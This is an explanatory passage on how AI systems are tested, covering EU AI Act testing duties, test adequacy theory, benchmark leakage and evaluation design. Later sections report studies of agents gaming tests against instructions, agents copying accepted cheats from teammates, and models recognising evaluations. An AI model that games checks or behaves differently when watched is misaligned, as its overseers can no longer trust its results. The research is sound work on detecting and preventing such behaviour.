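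Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, 25 passes out of 25 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%. The scenarios were chosen rather than randomly sampled, so the results show only how the system behaved under those conditions. The thresholds are also limited, because the developers did not derive these figures from an acceptable number of injuries. They adapted most of the thresholds from earlier work on pedestrian detection, took the 93% from an example in published safety guidance, and checked in the simulator that the figures suited SMIRK.

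### Testing duties under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service. Providers must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. These systems include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, so the duties could cover a model that the bank uses to decide who gets a loan, but probably not an assistant that only explains fees. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start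 on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Article 9 gives no figures. Technical standards are supposed to help, and a provider that follows the official ones can presume it complies with the requirements they cover. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, a provider has to choose its own metrics and thresholds and be ready to justify them.

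## How far examples can define the intended behaviour

A provider that has set its metrics and thresholds can check whether a system did well enough on the tested cases. Users will also send untested inputs, so the provider needs the test cases to define what the system should do with those. Kuwajima and colleagues' proposal to treat test data as the requirements specification also depends on this. Examples can define the intended behaviour for untested inputs only when combined with an assumption that teams often leave unwritten.

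### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the bank's assistant decides whether to open a payment dispute from ten yes/no facts, such as whether the customer has confirmed their identity and whether the payment is less than 120 days old. These facts can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. A rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

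Each correctly labelled example fixes the answer for one combination, which halves the number of rules that still fit. After 100 distinct examples, $2^{924}$ rules are left. For any combination that the bank has not tested, exactly half of these rules open a dispute and half refuse, so the 100 examples are no evidence either way. Adding more examples does not help with the combinations that are still untested. Even after 1,023 examples, two rules are left, and they give different answers for the last combination.

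People can learn from examples because they consider only a few of these rules. Suppose the bank knows that a single fact decides whether to open a dispute, but not which one. That leaves ten candidate rules, and one example can be enough to choose between them. If the right decision is to open the dispute when the customer has confirmed their identity and the other nine facts are false, identity must be the deciding fact. If every rule had been a candidate, the same example would have left $2^{1023}$ of them. Examples therefore define behaviour only together with an assumption about which rules are possible.

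### Testing as inference

In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a way to recognise a thorough test, one that a program can pass only if it has no errors. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion could meet Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements, as Zhu, Hall and May recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*.

Weyuker proposed a different standard in 1983. Someone who sees only the test inputs and the program's outputs tries to infer the program. If they succeed, the tests must have exercised its behaviour well. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, give the definition. Let $P$ be the program, $S$ its specification and $P_I$ the program inferred from the test results. The test set is "inference adequate" if

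$$P_I \equiv P \equiv S,$$

where $\equiv$ means that two programs give the same output for every input. If only $P_I \equiv P$ holds, the tests show what the program does, but the program may be wrong.

Bergadano and Gunetti add that adequacy always depends on which programs the inference can choose from, and in their method the tester describes these alternatives. A computer starts with no tests and looks for an alternative that agrees with the program under test on every test so far. It then searches for an input on which the two differ and adds that input to the test set. If the two never differ, it drops the alternative. The process ends when no alternatives are left. For a program that checks whether an item is in a list, for example, four optional clauses gave $2^4 = 16$ possible programs.

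Passing all the resulting tests guarantees that a program is correct if at least one of the alternatives is correct, but not otherwise. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, so the software stops searching for a difference after a limited time, even if it has not found one.

The bank can do something similar by hand. It shows a colleague the first five cases without the written rules and asks what the assistant's policy is. The colleague might conclude that the assistant declines questions about sports results and job applications and answers everything else. That policy fits all five cases, but the bank meant the assistant to decline everything outside finance. The two policies treat "What should I cook tonight?" differently, so the bank should add that question to the suite.

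### Allowing for some error

Weyuker's standard requires a perfect inference, which is rarely feasible. Walkinshaw (2011), in *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications*, relaxed it using Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The tester accepts a model that is wrong on a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and a small probability $\delta$ that the model is worse than that.

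To check whether a set of random tests is approximately adequate, the tester runs it, and a learning algorithm infers a model from the results. The tester then runs a second set, drawn in the same way, and compares the model's predictions with the system's outputs. If the share of wrong predictions is below $\varepsilon$, the first set was approximately adequate.

The framework also shows how many tests would be enough. If $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules, the tester needs

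$$m \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random tests to ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits them all has an error rate below $\varepsilon$. Suppose the bank knows that a dispute requires certain facts all to be true, but not which ones. Each of the ten facts is either required or not, so there are 1,024 candidate rules. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 199 random tests are enough. If every rule is a candidate, the formula gives about 14,256, which is far more than the 1,024 combinations that exist.

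Walkinshaw's own example, a system that changes state as it receives commands, has the same difficulty. With three possible commands and at most seven in a test, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{7722}$ candidate systems. For the same error levels, the formula gives about 356,000 random tests, though only 3,280 different command sequences are possible. The formula is useful only if the tester can narrow down the candidates much further.

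*Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, by Fraser and Walkinshaw, gives the example of a program that sorts people into five categories by body mass index. The boundary between "normal" and "overweight" should be 25, but the program uses 21. Five tests, one for each category, run every branch of the code and all give the right answer, so they miss the fault. Nobody could work out the program's boundaries from those five results.

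They ran the search for ten minutes on each of 12 small Java programs and repeated it 30 times. To compare test sets, they planted faults in the programs and counted how many each set detected. These are the average results for the body mass index program, where an adequacy of 1 would mean that the inferred model predicted the outputs perfectly:

| How the software chose the tests | Number of tests | Adequacy | Planted faults detected |
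|---|---|---|---|
| To run as many branches as possible | 5.0 | 0.05 | 85% |
| At random | 76.0 | 0.50 | 69% |
| To run the branches and allow accurate inference | 75.6 | 0.92 | 92% |

The tests chosen for inference detected more faults than the branch tests in 11 of the 12 programs, and more than the same number of random tests in nine. Inference required more tests, an average of about 35 per program compared with seven for branch coverage.

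A larger experiment made the link between adequacy and fault detection look weaker. *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2015) used 18 programs and a new measure of adequacy. PAC learning assumes that tests are drawn at random, but testers choose many tests deliberately and may have fewer than ten in total. The new method divides one test set into parts, infers a model from all but one part and predicts the results in the part left out.

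The correlation between adequacy and fault detection was −0.18 for programs that return a category and 0.02 for programs that return a number. After Fraser and Walkinshaw left out three programs whose faults were easy to detect, the correlations rose to 0.59 and 0.21. They excluded these programs after seeing the results, so the higher correlations are only weak evidence that adequacy and fault detection are linked.

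A high adequacy score can also mislead, because it measures only how well the tests define the behaviour they cover. A set of 76 tests that covered only the "underweight" and "normal" categories scored 0.97, while another set that covered all five categories scored 0.89. The score also depends on the learning algorithm. For one program, average adequacy was 0.51 with a neural network and 0.93 with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. Different algorithms can learn different rules, so choosing an algorithm means assuming which rules are candidates.

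### Choosing examples that settle the rule

Random tests are an inefficient way to identify a simple rule, because a person who knows the rule can choose much more informative ones. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. For a set $C$ of candidate rules, they define the teaching dimension as

$$\mathrm{td}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|.$$

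Here $T(c)$ contains every list of labelled examples that fits rule $c$ and no other candidate, and $|\tau|$ is the length of a list. The formula takes the length of the shortest such list for each rule, then the largest of these lengths, which is the number of examples needed for the rule that is hardest to teach.

The same lists can serve as tests. If a system follows one of the candidate rules and gives the right answer for every example on the intended rule's list, it gives the right answer for every input.

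Suppose three of the ten facts must be true for the assistant to open a dispute. Goldman and Kearns's result for rules of this kind implies that four examples are enough. In the first, only those three facts are true and the assistant should open the dispute, which shows that none of the other seven is required. In each of the other examples, a different one of the three is false and the assistant should refuse, which shows that fact is required. Random testing needed about 199 examples and could still leave a small error.

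Two examples can be enough to define a threshold. If a bank accepts transfers up to some limit in whole cents, then "$10,000.00, accept" and "$10,000.01, refuse" fit only one limit. If the bank instead drew 100 amounts at random between $0 and $20,000, the nearest amounts on either side of the limit would be about $400 apart on average. Two examples are enough here because no amount lies between neighbouring cents. If amounts could take any value, there would always be a gap between the two examples, and the limit could be anywhere in it.

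A box is the same idea in several dimensions. Say the bank offers loans of $1,000 to $50,000, in whole dollars, for 12 to 60 months. On a chart of amount against term, the acceptable loans form a rectangle, and six examples determine it:

| Amount | Term | Decision | Rules that the example excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12 months | Accept | Higher minimum amount or term |
| $50,000 | 60 months | Accept | Lower maximum amount or term |
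| $999 | 12 months | Refuse | Lower minimum amount |
| $1,000 | 11 months | Refuse | Lower minimum term |
| $50,001 | 60 months | Refuse | Higher maximum amount |
| $50,000 | 61 months | Refuse | Higher maximum term |

Goldman and Kearns prove that a box in $d$ dimensions needs $2 + 2d$ examples to define it, so a box in ten dimensions needs only 22. Any box that contains two acceptable points at opposite corners must also contain everything between them. Each of the box's $2d$ faces then needs its own example just outside to show that the box extends no further.

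This explains why testers choose values at and just beyond the edge of the expected range. If the rule is simple, those cases eliminate every competing rule of the same kind, and cases in the middle add nothing.

A few examples are not enough if the rule might have exceptions. Goldman and Kearns describe a set of candidate rules in which one accepts every input and each of the others refuses exactly one. To show that there is no exception, the teacher has to present every input. If the bank's loan rule might have a single exception anywhere, the bank would have to test every combination of amount and term instead of just the six examples.

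A neural network may follow a rule with several thresholds or small pockets of odd behaviour, like the braking system that failed at 40 m. Training favours some rules over others, or networks would do no better than chance on new data, but nobody can describe the favoured rules precisely enough to work out a short list of tests. If a model answers all six loan questions correctly, the bank knows that the model has not simply misplaced one of the limits at those points, but not that it is right about a $20,000 loan.

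The bank can recover the guarantee by moving the decision from the model to a short function. The assistant would extract the amount and term, and the function would compare them with the four limits. A programmer can read the function to confirm that it does nothing else, and then the six cases are enough to check the limits. The bank still has to test whether the assistant extracts the right numbers.

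### Models that match on one test and differ on another

Developers met this problem in practice well before current language models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same settings, and changed only the seed for the random numbers used in training. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour:

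| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Objects in varied settings and positions | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

All the models did badly on the stress tests, so the seed accounts for only a small part of the drop in performance. But the models' scores on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which would do better on pixelated ones, and a good result on one kind of image damage was a poor guide to results on another.

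D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. They compared ten versions that differed only in their random starting values. Performance varied more between versions on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. In a system for skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type also seemed to depend on the starting values, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

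This fault differs from the cancer models' reliance on the scanner's identification number, which raised their held-out scores. In an underspecified process, a model that works with the new camera can score just as well as one that doesn't, and the developers get one or the other by chance. A stress test lets them choose between the two, much as Bergadano and Gunetti's procedure adds an input that separates two programs.

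### What a prompt leaves open

A prompt also leaves several behaviours possible. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose prompt describes its task and tone but doesn't say whether to mention visas. Two models can both follow this prompt even if only one of them mentions visas.

Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements and checked the outputs against all 20. They used scripts for some checks and model judges for others. On a sample, the judges' verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

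GPT-4o, o3-mini and a Llama 3.3 model met 41.1% of the unstated requirements in more than 98% of outputs. But how often a model met an unstated requirement depended on the rest of the prompt, and varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as it did for stated requirements.

Success rates on unstated requirements were also more likely to drop sharply when the model changed. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. A developer who had looked at a few outputs in May could reasonably have thought the prompt was complete.

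These models are old, and the requirements came partly from a language model, though at least one of three human annotators had to consider each one important. Yang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the exact rates. They recommend that teams keep a list of all their requirements, including those the prompt doesn't mention, and test every one after each change.

### Stating properties that must always hold

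Formal properties, like additional examples, can narrow down the candidates for the intended behaviour. A property such as "a traffic light is never red and green at once" applies to every input, including those nobody has thought to test.

A single stated requirement can replace hundreds of examples. Suppose one of the ten facts in the dispute decision is whether the customer used the app or the website, and the bank states that this must make no difference. The decision then depends on nine facts, so the number of possible rules falls from $2^{1024}$ to $2^{512}$. The bank would need 512 labelled examples to eliminate as many rules. Each later example also settles two cases instead of one, because its answer holds for both the app and the website.

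Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that developers should write requirements for a model before they collect any data. Their first example uses 22 videos of road scenes, in which a model must label each object with terms such as "traffic light", "red" or "moving". There are 41 labels and 243 logical requirements on how they can combine. Six models that were advanced at the time broke at least one requirement in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever the confidence threshold for assigning a label. One model labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. The training labels also broke some of the requirements.

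The second example is diabetes risk. A patient's chance of developing the disease within ten years can't be lower than the chance within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues used four methods to train separate models for each period from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a large health study. With two of the methods, about 20% of patients received at least one set of predictions in which the risk fell as the period grew longer. With the other two, including neural networks, over 99% did. Average accuracy was a poor guide to how often a method broke the requirement, since the least accurate method at five years broke it least often.

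Developers can design some models so that no input can make them violate a given property. This gives stronger assurance than passing any number of test cases.

But a system can satisfy a property, or pass an invariance test, and still be wrong. A model that gives every patient the same steadily rising risk meets the diabetes requirement but is useless. The 243 road requirements don't specify which photographs show a red light, so people still have to provide labelled examples.

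### Writing principles and illustrating them

Many requirements can't be written as formal properties. The bank can't express "sound general advice" in logic, but it can write a principle in ordinary language and attach examples. The verdict on case 6 fits several policies if no reason is given with it. The assistant might be meant to answer anything about credit scores, or anything a job seeker asks. Rule 7 tells the assistant to answer the part of a question that is about money or credit, whatever the customer's reason for asking. This excludes the second policy and extends the first to mortgages and overdrafts.

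Examples can clarify the vague words in a principle. A customer may ask a bank's assistant how a divorce settlement affects their taxes, which concerns money but may not be the bank's business. One question that the assistant should answer and a similar one that it should decline show where the bank sets the limit. Other questions will fall between them, and two principles can conflict, so someone still has to decide new cases.

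Companies that develop large language models use this approach on a much larger scale in published documents that describe how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models against such documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Software turned the documents' statements into 2,360 prompts, and language models scored how well the answers followed the statements. Anthropic's models did best overall, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's own document. OpenAI's models tended to do better on statements about avoiding judgemental refusals and presenting a range of political opinions.

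A model can get an imperfect score without ignoring a clear principle, because the judge may be wrong or the principle may allow more than one interpretation. The audit also shows that a team with written principles still needs examples, because the researchers had to turn each statement into test cases before they could check it.

Writing down every principle has a drawback too, because models may follow each one less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the Llama model. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict.

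They therefore tried leaving out requirements that the model already met or that made it worse at meeting others. An automatic search for the best set of requirements to state in the prompt raised the Llama model's average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened its prompts by more than 40%. The search scored each prompt on all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt stated them. The bank could likewise keep its full list of principles with the suite and put only those the model needs in the prompt. It would have to repeat the search whenever the supplier changed the model.

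### Relying on a pretrained model

The third approach is to rely on a pretrained model to fill the gaps, because it has already learned from large amounts of human writing or many images. People can learn what a stop sign is from a few photographs because they already know about signs, snow and viewing angles. A pretrained model may have learned enough of the same background to generalise in a similar way. For a task where, as Berry suggests, what people do counts as correct, the developer wants the model to generalise as people do.

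There is good evidence that pretraining helps. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier pretrained on about 300 million other images. It correctly classified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for the smaller model, and 52.0% of the objects in varied settings, compared with 25.9%. In Yang and colleagues' study, at least one combination of model and prompt reliably met 65% of the requirements without being told to. The reasoning model o3-mini met unstated requirements about a fifth more often than the Llama model did.

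Pretraining makes some rules much more likely but still leaves more than one possible. D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 versions of the larger classifier from the same pretrained starting point. The versions were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on photographs with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, more than twice that of the smaller model.

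In Yang and colleagues' study, language models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% of those that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning travellers about bad weather. Newer models may well do better on both, but a model can't infer a decision that the bank has never made or published, as with case 6 before the bank wrote rule 7.

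The bank can therefore leave things like spelling and layout largely to the model, keeping a few cases to detect changes after an update. It should write down its conditional policies and devote more of its new cases to them. For example, a rule that applies only to joint accounts needs a question about a joint account and a nearly identical question about an account with one owner.

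## When a system is fitted to its tests

If the bank relies on its supplier's model to fill gaps in the written rules, good results on the test cases must carry over to other messages of the same kind. They may not if the model's training data contained the test cases, if its developers optimised it to satisfy a grader rather than a user, or if it behaves differently when an input looks like a test. Each of these can raise the pass rate without improving the service, as can the overfitting that occurs when developers choose versions by their scores.

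### Test cases in the training data

Leakage, also called contamination, happens when test cases or their answers reach the system before the test. At the bank, an engineer might paste case 6 and its reference answer into the prompt as an example. The assistant could then pass case 6 by copying the answer, so the bank would need a new question to check rule 7, perhaps one about credit scores and renting a flat.

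Public benchmarks, which are test suites that many developers share, leak more easily because language models learn from text collected across the web. *LeakScale* (2026) and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describe several ways to look for leaks:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Search the training data for the test cases | Needs access to the data, and a search for exact text misses paraphrases and translations |
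| Measure whether the model finds the test text unusually predictable | Text can be predictable without being memorised |
| Give the model half a question and see whether it completes the rest | The first half may give away the second |
| Compare the score with one on newly written questions | The new questions may be harder |

The *Benchleaking* researchers used a stricter check on four base models, which are language models that have not yet had further training as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test set. A question counted as leaked only if the output matched all of it, including any answer choices and the correct answer. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

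| Base model | Leaked: HumanEval (programming) | Leaked: OpenBookQA (science) | Leaked: GSM8K (arithmetic) | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 to 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 to 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 to 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 to 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but the recalculation also takes away credit for questions that the model could have answered without the leak, so the 16.6 points do not measure how much the leak raised its score. On OpenBookQA, the published figures imply that ERNIE was right on about 97% of the questions it did not recite, compared with 98.6% overall. It may be good at such questions, or its training data may have contained those too. Finding out which would require testing it on new questions.

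Removing duplicates may not fix a leak. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain scans for training tumour classifiers. The training data contained 460 of the test images, yet removing them from the test did not lower accuracy. Nearly all the test images the researchers could trace had another image of the same patient in the training data. If the bank trains a model on its chat logs, it should therefore split them into training and test sets by customer rather than by message.

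A leak can also include the rules of a hidden grader. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify vocal ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list the instructions, gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A model judge also found apparent hidden rules of this kind in Kimi K3.1 Pro's ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

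### Private and refreshed cases

The usual remedy is to keep test cases private, replace them regularly, or both. The history of SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real problems in open-source software, shows why. An agent has to fix each problem without seeing the tests that will check the fix. In 2024, OpenAI selected 500 tasks with the help of software engineers to form SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.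 The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

Systems can score much lower on new tasks than on an established benchmark. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best combination of agent and model solved 19.25% of recent tasks, but 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. Success was also somewhat higher on new tasks from software projects in the original benchmark (22.96%) than on those from other projects (18.89%), which is weak evidence that familiarity helped. The new tasks may also be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

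Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five types of contamination in *Benchmark Contamination* and conclude that a private test set prevents only the direct type. Another type arises during the test, so they recommend recording it with each run's score. Anthropic noticed what seems to be an example in its own tests, when Claude used the code history from earlier trials.

Refreshing the cases also makes versions harder to compare. Suppose the bank's old assistant passed 90% of a sample of messages from spring, and the new one passes 88% of a sample from autumn. The new assistant may be worse, or the autumn messages may be harder. The bank can check by running the old assistant on the autumn messages. If the old assistant passes only 84% of them, the new one is better. The bank has to run this check before the supplier withdraws the old model.

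For comparisons over several years, the bank can also keep a fixed private set of cases, as Waymo does with its driving scenarios. Another drawback of private cases is that outsiders cannot find the mistakes in them. Researchers found many of the faults in SWE-bench because its tasks and tests were public.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A system can also pass by satisfying the grader instead of the request, even if it has never encountered the test before, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. They either altered one expected answer or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The agents could read the tests, and their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and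 explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had violated its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On shorter problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Change in the cheating rate | Limit |
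|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, on LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% to 1% | On SWE-bench, it fell only from 66% to 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, on SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Hidden tests, on SWE-bench | Nearly to zero | Agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks |
| Tests that agents can read but not change, on SWE-bench | Lower for some models | Did not prevent every kind of cheating |

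The experiment shows that an agent can pass a visible test while ignoring a plain instruction, and that the setup around the model greatly affects how often this happens. However, these models are now old, and the rates do not measure how often an agent cheats when it could succeed honestly.

### Recounting solved problems with stronger tests

Weak tests let wrong solutions through even if nothing in the system's behaviour looks like cheating. SWE-bench mostly checks a system's fix with tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these tests may not cover everything a different fix could affect.

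UTBoost, an early re-evaluation, added tests to the benchmark and found that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without solving the problem, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched harder for gaps by having a language model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to reject any that passed.

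They then rechecked 11,041 fixes from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, compared with 105 for UTBoost. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Those scores date from the end of 2025. The best reported score had reached 80.9% by the time OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the original fix, and the researchers had to correct them. Even without those tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 fixes, or about 15%. Harder tasks did not have better tests, since success rates fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

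Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected fixes and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. They suspect that training models to pass tests encourages such shallow solutions, but their experiment does not establish the cause. The bank's script guards against a similar gap by checking both that a dispute exists and that it concerns the right payment.

Altering a familiar task can show whether a system has learned more than the expected solution. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the fall may be because the altered tasks are harder.

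### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in teams can copy each other's shortcuts. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete properly. In the first experiment, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after an automatic check accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

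Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent later ones. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better before the earlier cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on that cheat, and 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

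The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied widely between models. It raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Most experiments used only Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

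Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after the work passes hidden tests. The experiments did not include this step, but the recommendation fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating.

### Hidden tests and transcripts at the bank

The bank can measure how closely its assistant has been fitted to the visible cases. It writes 400 cases, divides them at random into two sets of 200, and lets the engineers see only one. Suppose that after several months of changes the assistant passes 98% of the visible cases and 91% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

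$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{200} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{200}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points},$$

so a gap of seven points is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The random division matters because otherwise the hidden cases might simply be harder.

A gap in scores does not show what caused it, so someone should also read transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a task. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that tests models on biology tasks, describes reading transcripts from a collection of 2,544. They showed what a pass rate alone would not have, that the model often referred to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its reasoning guessing what the test's writer wanted.

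Model judges can read far more transcripts than people can, but they miss a lot of cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, two Claude models detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In some of the cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse. People at the bank should therefore also read some of the transcripts that the judge marked as honest.

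### Recognising a test

Hidden tests do not help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each one was a test. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

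These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The source of the real conversations also affected the results, since the models tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more realistic than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones, but did not show that this difference affects their answers.

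Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing models' internal signals of a test altered their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied. In another study, adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

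Transcripts also cannot settle whether a model has recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks, but says they probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. This uncertainty already affects decisions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

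One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute collected real tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code to check how realistic its test scenarios were. The paper distinguishes between signs of a test in the task and signs in the surroundings. An odd request that occurs in both tests and real work should make the system equally suspicious in both, so the test can still predict behaviour. An artificial file system that appears only in tests is more of a problem, because the system could use it to recognise a test.

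### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A model judge identified bad replies, and the researchers used their rate to forecast the rate after release. Once the new model was released, they applied the same judge to real conversations with it and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

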